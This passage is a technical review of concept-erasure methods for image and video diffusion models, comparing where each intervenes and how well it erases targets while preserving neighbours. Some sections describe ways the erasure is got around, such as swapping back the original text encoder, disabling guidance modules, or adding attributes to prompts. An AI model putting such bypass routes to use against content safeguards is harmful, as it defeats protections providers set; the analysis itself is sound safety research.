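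Here $\lambda$ is a threshold and $s_S$ is a strength. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a cap at 1.) Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 for the empty prompt, 0.7 for "a horse in a field" and 0.8 for "horse", the concept the provider wants to suppress. The difference $0.7-0.8=-0.1$ is below a threshold of 0.01, and with $s_S=1000$ the factor $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the result is $0.2+7.5\times(0.5-0.6)=-0.55$, whereas ordinary guidance would give 3.95.

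SLD can also wait some steps before it intervenes, so that the picture's composition is already set. A momentum term strengthens corrections that keep the same direction from step to step. Schramowski and colleagues suggest four settings, because a professional artist and a four-year-old child need different limits. For nudity, the medium setting tended to add a bikini and the stronger ones something closer to a dress. The provider can change the targets by editing a line of text, which by default lists hate, violence, nudity and other themes.

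SLD's maximum setting reduced the share of images flagged as inappropriate on the I2P prompts from 39% to 9%. A negative prompt is a simpler alternative that replaces the empty prompt with $c_S$ and needs no third prediction. It reduced the share to 18%, about the same as SLD's medium setting at 19%. SLD's main advantages over it are therefore that it gives finer control and still lets users write their own negative prompts.

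### Removing a direction from the prompt or the attention values

Other generation-time methods remove the target before the denoiser has finished using the text. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of phrases for the unwanted concept and uses their embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C$. The matrix $P_C=C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$ then projects any embedding onto the space spanned by the columns of $C$.

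To find the words that matter, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the others and measures how far the average lies from that space. If leaving out a token moves the average clearly further away, the token was contributing to the unwanted concept. SAFREE then replaces the embedding $e$ of each such token with

$$e'=P_I(I-P_C)\,e$$

The factor $I-P_C$ removes the part of the embedding that lies in the unwanted space. $P_I$ then projects the result back onto the space spanned by the prompt's own averages, which keeps the denoiser's input close to the prompt's content. SAFREE uses the new embeddings for only some of the denoising steps, and it also weakens certain coarse image features. When Yoon and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o identified him in 35% of images with SAFREE and 95% with UCE. It recognised other artists in 85% of cases with SAFREE and 98% with UCE.

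AdaVD makes a similar projection inside the cross-attention layers. It leaves the queries and keys alone and changes only the values, which carry what each word contributes to the picture. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* gives the formula, in which $t$ is the target's value and $v$ the value of a token in the prompt:

$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{\langle t,v\rangle}{\langle t,t\rangle}\,t$$

The fraction measures how much of the target is in $v$. The gate $\delta$ is close to zero when the two vectors point in different directions and rises as they align. *ActErase* (Sun et al., 2026) describes this adjustment as token-by-token, so AdaVD can act strongly on "Snoopy" and hardly at all on "beach" in the same prompt.

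*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* argues that $t$ also contains things that other concepts need, such as the general look of a cartoon. Its own method, CARE, therefore collects the values of $M$ concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix $B$, and replaces $t$ in the fraction and in the final factor with

$$d=\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts share. Here $\gamma$ is a setting, not GLoCE's threshold. A large $\gamma$ gives the same result as AdaVD, while a small one protects the kept concepts more. The two-dimensional example from closed-form editing shows the effect, now with horse and donkey as values, donkey as the only kept concept and the gate fully open.

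| Concept | Original | AdaVD | CARE, $\gamma=0.5$ | CARE, $\gamma$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (target) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.24, 0.43) | (0.64, 0.48) |
| Donkey (kept) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.80) | (0.8, 0.6) |

AdaVD removes horse completely but also removes most of donkey. With $\gamma$ near zero, CARE leaves donkey unchanged but also leaves much of horse in place. It then removes the direction $(0.6,-0.8)$, the same one SPEED would use for a weight edit that keeps donkey fixed.

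The measurements follow the same pattern. With Snoopy as the only target, CARE did slightly better than AdaVD at both erasing and preserving. With Snoopy and Mickey Mouse as targets, CARE preserved other characters better but erased Mickey less thoroughly, with a CLIP score of 22.55 for Mickey, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD and 26.57 for the original model. The paper took AdaVD's figures from an earlier evaluation instead of running it again, so the smallest differences mean little.

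That comparison also shows that leaving the weights unchanged doesn't always protect other concepts. After each method had erased Snoopy, the FID between Mickey images made before and after the erasure was 38.4 for Concept Ablation, which changes the weights. SLD and AdaVD both leave the weights unchanged, but SLD scored worse than Concept Ablation, at 48.1, and AdaVD scored much better, at 5.7. AdaVD's gate probably explains much of the difference between the two, because it stays nearly closed for most other words.

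### Switching off learned features

AdaVD gets its direction from the target's name. A sparse autoencoder, like the one in SAeUron, learns a large set of unlabelled directions, called features, from the model's activations. A single number in the denoiser's activations usually contributes to many concepts, so setting it to zero would disturb all of them. But each feature tends to stand for something recognisable, because the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations from only a few features at a time.

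SAeUron erases a concept by reversing its features. If $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at one position and $w_i$ is the direction it adds, the reconstruction after erasure is

$$\hat{x}'=b+\sum_{i\notin F}z_iw_i-m\sum_{i\in F}z_iw_i$$

$F$ is the set of features that are active mainly on images of the target, $m$ is a positive number and $b$ is the learned offset. Suppose a position on a horse's back activates a "horse" feature at 3 and a "brown" feature at 2. With $m=1$, SAeUron changes the 3 to −3 and leaves the 2 unchanged, so the animal's colour could survive in its replacement. Setting $m=0$ would only switch the "horse" feature off, whereas a positive $m$ pushes the image away from horses, much as ESD pushes away from a concept rather than only making the model ignore the word.

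Whether the erasure also affects donkeys depends on which features the autoencoder has learned. If it has separate features for the two animals, donkeys should be unaffected, but suppressing a single feature for hoofed animals would affect both. The autoencoder must be trained first, but it can then be used for many targets, and adding a target only requires choosing more features.

### Time per image and changes on request

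Yoon and colleagues timed several methods on one A6000 graphics card, with nudity as the target and 100 denoising steps per image.

| Method | Preparation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | about 4,500 s | 6.78 s |
| UCE | about 1 s | 6.78 s |
| SLD, maximum setting | none | 9.82 s |
| SAFREE | none | 9.85 s |

SLD and SAFREE made each image take about 45% longer to generate. SLD is slower because it needs three noise predictions per step instead of two. At these speeds, the added time exceeds ESD's training time after about 1,500 images, and UCE's editing time after the first image. SPM, AdaVD and CARE should slow generation much less, because they add only a few vector operations to a layer and don't require extra runs of the denoiser.

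These methods take extra time but give the provider flexibility. Using the same copy of the model, a provider can apply SLD's strong setting to a children's account and its weak setting to an adult's, or remove an artist's SPM as soon as the artist grants a licence. Separate modules can also be combined. Lyu and colleagues add up the corrections of several SPMs, each with its own strength. Huang and colleagues average the outputs of several erasers, so each of two erasers works at half strength, and they show the combined results only on example images.

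### Who can switch the erasure off?

Lee and colleagues object that users can disable guidance methods such as SLD. Anyone who has the files can also run the model without GLoCE, because its gate depends on the features at each position and no fixed weight matrix can reproduce it. The same is true of SPM when its strength depends on the prompt. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) offers two versions of its method. One works during generation, and the paper describes it as a safety filter. The other changes the weights for permanent unlearning.

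The objection that users can remove an added module is much weaker when a provider runs the model itself and controls everything between the prompt and the image. Users can still look for prompts that get past the module, but they can do the same with edited weights. Reversibility is then an advantage, because only the provider can remove the module. A module also lets the provider suppress content without telling anyone, and Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses SLD to disclose what it suppresses.

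However, the company that runs a service isn't always the one that built the safeguard. On lexica.art, an independent image service, Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts that Stable Diffusion's safety checker normally blocks, and got the images, apparently without restriction. Stable Diffusion's developers supplied the checker, but the service decided whether to use it.

Permanently editing a model's weights offers the most protection when the developer does it before the first release. Once the original weights are public, someone who dislikes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited to remove nudity can download the unedited one.

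## Where in the model can a method intervene, and do those places exist in newer models?

Permanent edits and removable modules both must act on a specific part of the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, information about a concept such as a horse passes from the text encoder through the cross-attention layers into the rest of the U-Net. Xie and colleagues order their intervention levels along this route, from shallow to deep. Newer models lack some of these parts, so a level is useful for them only if it describes a function that every model must perform, rather than just a component of one design.

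### The text encoder

Other models use the same CLIP text encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their denoisers expect the same embeddings. If a developer retrains the encoder so that "horse" produces an embedding like that of "animal", anyone can copy the new encoder into one of those models without changing its denoiser, which will then receive the altered embedding. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by Liu and Tan that applied text-encoder unlearning to video models.

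An edited encoder can be reused only in models that share that encoder. According to *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion 3 uses three encoders: two versions of CLIP and a larger language encoder called T5. A developer who edits only one of them leaves "horse" intact in the other two. Encoders that can be swapped between models also let users restore the concept. The original CLIP encoder is public, so a user who has the edited model's files can put it back.

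Methods at this level differ in how much of the encoder they change. Xie and colleagues describe Few-shot Unlearning, which updates the feed-forward layers and the last self-attention layer using four real images of the target. It works less well on broad or abstract concepts such as "church" and "freedom". All of these methods change only what the denoiser receives, so the denoiser could still draw an erased concept, such as a horse, if a suitable embedding reached it in some other way.

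### Cross-attention

A method can change what cross-attention transmits, as UCE does with the keys and values, or it can change how much attention the image pays to a word. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) takes the second approach and calls it attention re-steering. Xie and colleagues write its loss as

$$L_{\mathrm{FMN}}=\sum_{a\in A}\lVert a\rVert_2^2$$

where $A$ contains the attention maps of the target's tokens. Each map lists how much weight every position in the image gives to one token.

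Suppose an image position on the horse's back puts an attention weight of 0.6 on "horse", 0.3 on "field" and 0.1 on everything else in the prompt. Training pushes the weight on "horse" towards zero. The weights must still add up to one, so if the other tokens keep their proportions, "field" rises towards 0.75 and the rest towards 0.25. The remaining words then determine what the model generates at that position, so nobody has to choose an anchor. But the embedding of "field" still carries some information about the horse, a problem that the first step of MACE addresses.

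*Forget-Me-Not* replaces the model's ordinary training loss with one that developers can apply to any cross-attention layer. Applying it to every cross-attention layer in the U-Net worked best for most of the concepts tested.

### The rest of the U-Net

Deeper in the U-Net, a method has to find the concept before it can remove it. *ConceptPrune* (2024) finds and removes "skilled neurons" without any training. It searches the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which process each position in the image separately. To erase horses, the method would run the model on prompts with a horse and on reference prompts without one, starting both from the same random noise so that only the wording differs. It would record how strongly each neuron responds over 50 denoising steps, score the neurons by comparing the two sets of prompts, and remove those most specific to horses. Two settings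 control what share of the neurons to remove and how to combine results from different time steps.

CAD, another pruning method in the survey, tests each component $w$ by switching it off:

$$J(c,w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x_t,c)-f_{-w}(x_t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for the noisy image $x_t$ and the concept $c$, and $f_{-w}$ is the output without the component. A high score means that the picture of a horse depends on that component. But the score alone can't distinguish a component that draws horses from one that draws the outline of any animal, so a comparison with other prompts is also needed, as in ConceptPrune.

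Pruning relies on the concept being concentrated in a few places. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *EraseSAE* that removing a neuron also harms the other concepts it helps represent. Sparse autoencoders like SAeUron's are meant to solve this problem. Xie and colleagues give a similar warning about pruning.

### ESD-x and ESD-u

ESD is the cleanest test of whether the level matters, because ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net, both with the same loss. Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" with both at the same strength, $\eta=3$, and generated images from the I2P prompts, most of which don't mention nudity. The table gives the share of images that two classifiers labeled inappropriate.

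| Type of prompt | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Shocking | 52% | 46% | 32% |
| Hate | 40% | 30% | 19% |
| Violence | 43% | 41% | 34% |

ESD-u reduced the share for sexual prompts by about two thirds and ESD-x by about one third. ESD-u was also less specific. Violence was not the target, but the share for violent prompts fell by 21% with ESD-u, compared with 5% with ESD-x. This side effect is welcome in a safety filter, but it is a drawback when erasing one painter's style, because other painters' styles may be affected too.

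In Gandikota and colleagues' user study of artistic styles, participants also rated imitations of artists who had not been erased. These imitations scored 2.92 out of 5 after ESD-x had erased a different artist, compared with 3.21 for the original model, 2.50 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 for a negative prompt. ESD-x still did some damage to other styles, changing those images by 0.21 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compared with an average of 0.38 across ten artists for images in the erased style.

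Cross-attention edits can suppress a concept when a prompt uses a synonym of the erased phrase, though far from completely. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted for the "Eiffel Tower". The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited models.

The ESD paper does not fully compare ESD-x with ESD-u. It supports the claim that ESD-u damages other styles only with example images, and it reports image-quality scores after erasing nudity only for ESD-u. Li, Deng and colleagues later measured erasure and quality for both variants on Wan2.1, a video model, with nine kinds of object as targets. A classifier recognised the targets in 77.8% of frames from the original model, 66.4% with ESD-x and 63.5% with ESD-u. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video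 counterpart of FID, rose from 147 to 221 with ESD-x and to 254 with ESD-u. ESD-u, the deeper edit, again erased more and did more damage. But both variants erased so little that this is weak evidence, and the test required erasing many concepts from one model at once, which ESD was not designed for.

### Are deeper edits more robust and more expensive?

Computing time depends much more on a method's optimisation strategy than on how deep in the model it intervenes. This fits poorly with part of the survey's rule, which is that shallow edits are portable and need little compute, while deep ones are robust but need a lot. ESD-x and ESD-u take the same number of training steps, although they edit different layers. UCE takes seconds and Concept Ablation minutes, although both act on cross-attention. ConceptPrune works deep in the U-Net without any training, while AdvUnlearn trains only the text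 encoder, the shallowest level, and needs 24 hours.

The rule's claim about robustness has better support. ESD-u suppressed nudity more strongly than ESD-x on prompts that mostly don't name it, as the rule predicts. The reason, according to Wang, Li and colleagues, is that editing cross-attention alone leaves traces of the concept in the network's other pathways, and an attack can rebuild the concept from them.

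AdvUnlearn is a counterexample, since it trains only the text encoder but resists attacks with altered prompts far better than ESD. Its adversarial training alone could explain this, but in AdvUnlearn's own experiments, the same kind of training gave a worse balance between robustness and image quality when applied to the denoiser than to the shallower text encoder.

This is probably because these attacks change the prompt, and every prompt passes through the text encoder. Editing deeper in the model has no advantage against an attack that the encoder can already stop, but it matters more against someone who has the model's files and can swap the encoder. Any claim that a method is robust should therefore specify what the attacker can do.

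The survey's ratings don't settle the question. Its two tables of ratings, one grouped by level and one by strategy, disagree about six of the twelve combinations. For instance, the effectiveness of adversarial training on the text encoder is "high" in one table and "moderate" in the other. The rule about depth rests on these ratings, which are the surveyors' judgements rather than measurements.

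### What changed in FLUX

FLUX, an image model with 12 billion weights, differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in its training, its architecture and its text encoders. The change in training matters least for erasure. FLUX uses flow matching, in which the network learns to move along a straight line between an image and noise. With $z$ for the image's latent, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $t$ running from 0 to 1, the mixture and the velocity that the network predicts are

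$$z_t=(1-t)z+t\epsilon,\qquad u=\epsilon-z=\frac{\epsilon-z_t}{1-t}$$

The last expression shows that a predicted velocity can be converted into predicted noise if $z_t$ and $t$ are known. The ESD target combines two predictions with the weights $1+\eta$ and $-\eta$, which add up to one, so the same formula works for velocities. Li, Deng and colleagues trained ESD on velocities, and *GEM* (2026) includes a version for FLUX. The Double Projections paper by Zhang and colleagues is therefore too strict when it calls ESD incompatible with flow matching on the grounds that ESD operates on noise.

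The change in architecture causes more trouble. FLUX has a transformer in place of the U-Net, and it treats the words and the patches of the image as one long sequence. In its dual-stream blocks, words and patches have separate weights but share a single attention operation, called joint attention:

$$Q=[Q_I;Q_T],\qquad K=[K_I;K_T],\qquad V=[V_I;V_T]$$

The subscripts $I$ and $T$ stand for image and text, and the semicolons mean that the two parts are stacked. Every patch can attend to every word and every other patch, and the words can attend to the patches. FLUX also has single-stream blocks, in which words and patches share the same weights.

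FLUX has attention in every block, though Xie and colleagues wrongly call it "attention-free". It has no separate layer that only passes information from text to image. *GEM* points out that such models lack the cross-attention blocks that older methods edited. Its comparison omits Receler and STEREO because the methods or their code didn't work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

UCE, a closed-form editing method, calculates its new weights from fixed text embeddings, which the later blocks of FLUX do not receive. FLUX's blocks repeatedly update the text representations and mix in information from the image, so the input to a later block's text keys depends on the image. Editing the embedding layers, as Zhang and colleagues do on FLUX, avoids this problem because the text representations there do not yet contain image information.

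#### How T5 spreads a concept

FLUX encodes the prompt with T5 as well as CLIP. In CLIP, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so meaning builds up towards the end of the prompt, whereas in T5 every token attends to all the others. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects erasure by setting the attention values of selected tokens to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the content words removed Snoopy, while zeroing the end-of-text markers worked better for nudity. In FLUX, neither reliably removed the target, because T5 had spread the target's meaning over the whole prompt.

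A method that edits one word's embedding can therefore miss much of the concept in FLUX. Zhou and colleagues represent the target by averaging over all the valid tokens in its name. T5 also makes it harder to choose which concepts to preserve. Fan, Jiang and colleagues found that standard similarity scores work less well with T5's sentence-level embeddings, so they prompt a language model for unrelated concepts instead.

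### Four new places to act

#### EraseAnything++ and attention to the target

EraseAnything++ trains LoRA adapters inside the transformer. It extends EraseAnything, whose losses, according to *FlowErase-RL*, include the ESD loss on velocities and a penalty on attention at the positions of the target's tokens. The penalty has the same purpose as attention re-steering in Forget-Me-Not, but it applies to attention in a joint layer.

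The new version also controls how erasure and preservation compete during training. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_p$ that of the preservation loss. When a step along $g_e$ would harm preservation by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the method replaces it with

$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\frac{-g_p\cdot g_e-\varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}$$

Suppose $g_e=(1,0)$ and $g_p=(-0.6,0.8)$. They conflict because their dot product is −0.6. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the new direction is $(0.7,0.4)$. Its dot product with $g_p$ is −0.1, which is the most harm $\varepsilon$ permits, and training still moves mostly towards erasure. Fan, Jiang and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the total rise in the preservation loss is at most roughly the sum over all steps of the tolerance times the step size. The guarantee covers only the concepts in that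 loss. To save time, the program estimates $\lambda$ as it goes instead of computing both gradients separately at every step.

#### Z-Erase and shared weights

*Z-Erase* (2026) deals with models built entirely from single-stream blocks, such as Z-Image Turbo. In these blocks, the same key matrix handles both the word "horse" and every patch of the picture, so an edit meant for the word also disturbs the image. Z-Erase separates the effects on the two kinds of token. In its experiments, every fine-tuning method in the comparison needed this separation to work properly and keep the model's images from collapsing. With it, ESD-x erased objects, styles and abstract concepts from Z-Image Turbo slightly better than both versions of Concept Ablation.

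#### Uni-AdaVD and the text's values

Uni-AdaVD extends AdaVD, which removes the target's direction from the values in cross-attention. To find the equivalent place in FLUX, Zhou and colleagues swapped parts of the joint attention between a prompt for a cat and one for a dog. Swapping the values turned one animal into the other, but swapping the keys changed little, which suggests that the values carry a subject's identity and the keys mostly direct attention. Uni-AdaVD changes only the values that come from the text, to avoid altering the image's information.

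This result suggests that tests on FLUX may have understated what older losses could achieve. *GEM* adapts ESD and Concept Ablation by training the query and key matrices in the dual-stream blocks, but the values may matter more for what appears in the picture. Exchanging keys isn't the same as training them, so only a direct comparison with training the value matrices could settle this.

#### Differential Vector Erasure and the velocity

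Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, leave the inside of the network alone and correct its prediction. They use the velocity from noise to image, $v=-u$, and compute it for the user's prompt, the target and the anchor. With $d=v_{\mathrm{anchor}}-v_{\mathrm{target}}$, they measure how far the user's velocity points towards the anchor:

$$s=\frac{v\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

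A negative $s$ means that the picture is heading towards the target. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the program corrects the velocity:

$$v'=v+\gamma(\tau-s)\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Suppose the target's velocity is $(1,0)$ and the anchor's is $(0,1)$. The table shows what happens to three prompts with strength $\gamma=1$.

| Prompt | Velocity | $s$ | Result, $\tau=0$ | Result, $\tau=-0.3$ |
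|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.57 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.29) |
| Donkey | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.28 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.70, 0.30) |
| Castle | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.35 | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.20, 0.70) |

With the threshold $\tau$ at zero, erasing horse leaves castle unchanged but also changes donkey. Lowering $\tau$ protects donkey but removes less of horse. Raising $\gamma$ then strengthens the correction for horse without affecting donkey. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues use $\gamma=3$ and $\tau=-15$ on FLUX.

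The corrections reportedly become negligible in the last steps, because the earlier ones have already redirected the image. A provider can therefore save time by stopping the corrections early, since the basic method needs two extra predictions per step for each target. Alternatively, the provider can calculate average differences in advance and load them during generation.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues argue that their method suits flow matching especially well because flow matching follows smooth, nearly straight paths. But the difference $d$ is a rescaled difference between noise predictions, the same quantity that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion use. The survey's list of levels doesn't include the place where their method acts, but that place already existed in diffusion models.

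### Video and the worst frame

A video model has to keep an object consistent across frames, so its attention also connects patches across time. Fan, Jiang and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate along these connections and that a concept can drift over a long clip. EraseAnything++ therefore erases the target concept in a few reference frames, then carries the change through the later transformer layers.

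The average frame can hide such failures. If $s_f$ is a classifier's confidence that the target appears in frame $f$ of a clip with $F$ frames, Li, Deng and colleagues define the reactivation gap as

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\max_f s_f-\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}s_f$$

Suppose a horse is clearly visible in four frames of an 81-frame clip and absent from the rest. Any viewer would notice the horse, and the worst frame scores 100%, but the average score across all frames is only 4.9%, which looks like a success.

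Their method, FADE, starts with a closed-form edit of the text's keys and values. It uses an average of the target's name and four phrases that describe it in motion. It then trains a low-rank adapter on the first feed-forward layer of each block:

$$\Delta W x=B_0D_0x+B_1\big(\phi(f,t)\odot D_1x\big)$$

The first term works the same way in every frame. In the second, a small network $\phi$ sets the strength for each frame and denoising step, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Part of the training loss covers only the three frames that leak most. In pilot runs, Li, Deng and colleagues found that averaging over all frames let many clean frames offset a bad one, while using only the worst frame made training unstable.

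They then removed parts of the method. The worst-frame figures below are the average plus the gap.

| Version | Average frame | Worst frame | Gap | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% | 7.6% | 2.7 | 158.8 |
| Same strength in every frame | 4.2% | 12.7% | 8.5 | 182.6 |
| No closed-form edit | 17.1% | 25.3% | 8.2 | 225.0 |
| One adapter for all targets | 1.8% | 2.7% | 0.9 | 729.1 |

The version with equal strength in every frame does slightly better than the full method on the average frame, but the full method does better on the worst frame. A small gap isn't enough either, since the version in the last row removes almost all traces of the targets but ruins the video. The paper reports the gap only for versions of FADE, and its only evidence that other methods let concepts reappear in single frames is example clips.

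*EraseSAE* intervenes at a different place in video models, the activations of one transformer layer. Wang, Li and colleagues test the layers to find one that carries the target's meaning without controlling too much of the picture's structure. They then train a sparse autoencoder on that layer's activations, preserving the layout of each frame so that the autoencoder's features show where the target appears. The method erases only in those regions and varies the strength with the denoising step. They report 34.5% better erasure accuracy than the strongest competing method.

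### Which levels survive a change of architecture?

Some newer models still use cross-attention. Wan2.1 is a transformer trained with flow matching, like FLUX, but text can influence its video only through the keys and values of its cross-attention layers. UCE therefore has the place to intervene that it needs, but this wasn't enough to make it effective. Li, Deng and colleagues found that it reduced the detection of targets only from 77.8% to 71.6%. MACE did best among the four image methods they transferred, reducing detection to 54.0%.

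FADE is a better test of whether a level carries over, because it relies on the same two functions in models with different architectures. Its closed-form edit needs the matrices that turn text into keys and values, and its adapters need a feed-forward layer that processes the video. Wan2.1 has these matrices in cross-attention, HunyuanVideo-1.5 has them in a separate text stream, and CogVideoX uses the same matrices for text and video. On five kinds of object, FADE removed 94% of the detected targets from the small version of Wan2.1, 92% from CogVideoX and 87% from HunyuanVideo-1.5, while FVD rose by 8%, 8% and 17% respectively. The CogVideoX result is somewhat surprising given the collapses that *Z-Erase* describes, because editing shared matrices also changes how the model processes the video. One possible reason is that FADE's adapters do most of the erasing.

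| Function | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX | Wan2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the prompt into embeddings | CLIP | CLIP and T5 | A version of T5 |
| Bring the text into the picture | Cross-attention | Text keys and values in joint attention | Cross-attention |
| Build up the picture | Rest of the U-Net | Parts of the same transformer blocks | Self-attention and feed-forward layers |
| Predict the next change | Noise | Velocity | Velocity |

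The text encoder level still exists in newer models because they need some way to read the prompt, although a developer may now have to edit several encoders. The cross-attention level still exists only if we define it by what it does. FLUX has no layers with that name, but it still has keys and values for the text. Zhou and colleagues find these keys and values even in autoregressive image generators, which produce a picture piece by piece and have no denoising steps.

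ESD-u trains the U-Net layers that remain once cross-attention is excluded, whatever their function. The equivalent layers are easy to identify in Wan2.1, but FLUX has no obvious equivalent because the same layers bring in the text and relate the parts of the image to one another. Feed-forward layers also have different functions in different models. Open-Sora 2.0, another video model, has separate feed-forward layers for text and video, and an earlier method edits the ones for text. Wan2.1 has only one per block, which processes the video, and when Li, Deng and colleagues tried a closed-form edit there, it damaged the motion in videos unrelated to the target.

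The three-axis scheme omits the fourth function in the table, although Safe Latent Diffusion already acted on it in 2022. Differential Vector Erasure also acts on it in FLUX, and does not depend on which layers produced the prediction. This method would not work in autoregressive generators because they predict neither noise nor velocity.

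## What counts as one concept, and why do its neighbours suffer?

Every erasure method starts with a description of the target, usually a word or two. Xie and colleagues define a concept as a "semantically meaningful and generative unit", which covers the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's style, freedom and violence. This definition doesn't settle where a concept ends. If erasing "dog" also erases labradors, some researchers count that as a success and others as damage.

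### Kinds of target

| Kind of target | Example | Why its boundary is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Horse | Includes mares and foals, resembles donkeys |
| Identity | A celebrity, Snoopy | Shares most features with other faces or cartoons |
| Style | Van Gogh | Affects the whole picture and overlaps with other painters |
| Broad category | Nudity, violence | Takes many forms, which prompts often don't name |
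| Unprompted content | Watermarks, QR codes | Has no word in the prompt |
| Combination | "Boys" with "beer" | Each word is harmless alone |

Most tests target objects because image classifiers recognise them reliably, but the full range of targets is wide. *GrOCE* includes example images for an action ("run"), an expression ("smile") and a character type ("fairy"). It tests "violence" with the prompt "Two men are fighting", and "monster" with prompts about a mummy, a zombie, a Hydra and a Chimera. None of these prompts contains the target word, so a method that acts only on the word "monster" would fail to remove any of the four creatures.

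Watermarks are even harder, so Geom-Erasing must first describe them in words. It then uses the description as a negative prompt during training, as if the watermark were an ordinary concept.

To erase a combination of concepts, a method must remove the pairing but keep each concept. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that many combinations can express the same harmful theme. If the theme is children drinking alcohol, erasing "boys" with "beer" leaves "girls" with "wine". Their method, COGFD, uses a language model to build a graph of concepts and the logical relations between them, and uses the graph to find combinations that share a theme. It then separates the high-level features that occur together in these combinations. Nie and colleagues aim to harm the individual concepts as little as possible.

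An edit to a single word can't erase only the combination of a boy and a beer. If UCE redirected "beer" to "lemonade", beer would disappear from pictures of adults too. The information that a boy and a beer belong to the same scene arises only in the text encoder, where the words mix, or in the denoiser, where parts of the picture mix.

### Erasing a category but not its members

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasing a concept also removes everything that falls under it. They sorted 79 kinds of object from COCO into 11 superclasses, such as vehicle, food and furniture. For each object they wrote 64 prompts, one with the bare name and 63 with one, two or three attributes of size, colour and material, as in "a small red wooden car". They applied six erasure methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn) to Stable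 Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images for each of the 5,056 prompts, or 20,224 images per model. They then used CLIP and three visual question-answering models to check what each image contained.

Erasing a superclass left its members almost unaffected. The table gives the share of images that CLIP still assigned to the erased superclass when the prompts named its members.

| Erased superclass | Original model | Range across the six methods |
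|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

The share stayed above 80% with every method for seven of the eleven superclasses. (The paper's text gives this number as six in one place and eight in another, but its results table supports seven.) In the paper's example, the model still drew a bicycle after "vehicle" was erased with any of the methods shown.

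This is unsurprising, because methods such as UCE and ESD receive only the word "vehicle" as their target. A developer who wanted to erase all vehicles would have to list the types. The study therefore measures how little a category name covers by default, not whether the methods could erase vehicles if the types were listed.

Adding attributes to a prompt also got around the erasure. When the target was an object, prompts for the object and its variants still produced it in 23% to 34% of images, as classified by CLIP, compared with 93% for the original model. Erasure failed more often for variants further from the bare name. In one example, every method shown removed "a bird" but not "a red bird".

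Recognition of concepts that should have survived also fell, from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and it fell most for those closest to the target. After "blue couch" was erased, the models could no longer draw a blue chair. The same edit can thus be both too narrow and too broad, because what it removes from the model doesn't match what the word covers.

#### Attributes that move to another object

Saha and colleagues also found that erasing an object can transfer its colour to another object in the prompt. When they erased "couch" and then asked for "a blue couch and a potted plant", the couch disappeared but the plants turned blue. Tests with one object per prompt would miss this side effect.

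To measure this, they used prompts that gave an attribute to the target but not to a second object. In images from the original model, CLIP detected the attribute on the second object 35% of the time, so the model already mixed up attributes fairly often. After erasure, the figure rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM) across the six methods.

Attention maps suggest how this happens. When the original model is given "a wooden bench and a bird", the attention to "wooden" comes mostly from the positions where the bench appears. The erasure methods remove the effect of "bench" but leave "wooden" in the prompt, so that attention shifts to the bird, which comes out wooden.

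All these tests involve everyday objects and attributes that software can check. According to the paper's limitations section, the study leaves out methods based on fine-tuning, but the results include two of them, ESD and AdvUnlearn. Both showed the same side effects as the closed-form methods.

### Drawing the boundary at siblings

A developer can state the boundary explicitly. SELECT, the method by Zhang and colleagues that favours sibling concepts as anchors, also uses siblings to mark where the erasure should stop. It defines the siblings of a target $c$ as

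$$\mathrm{SEC}(c)=\{a:\ \mathrm{parent}(a)=\mathrm{parent}(c),\ a\neq c,\ \mathrm{Excl}(a,c)=1\}$$

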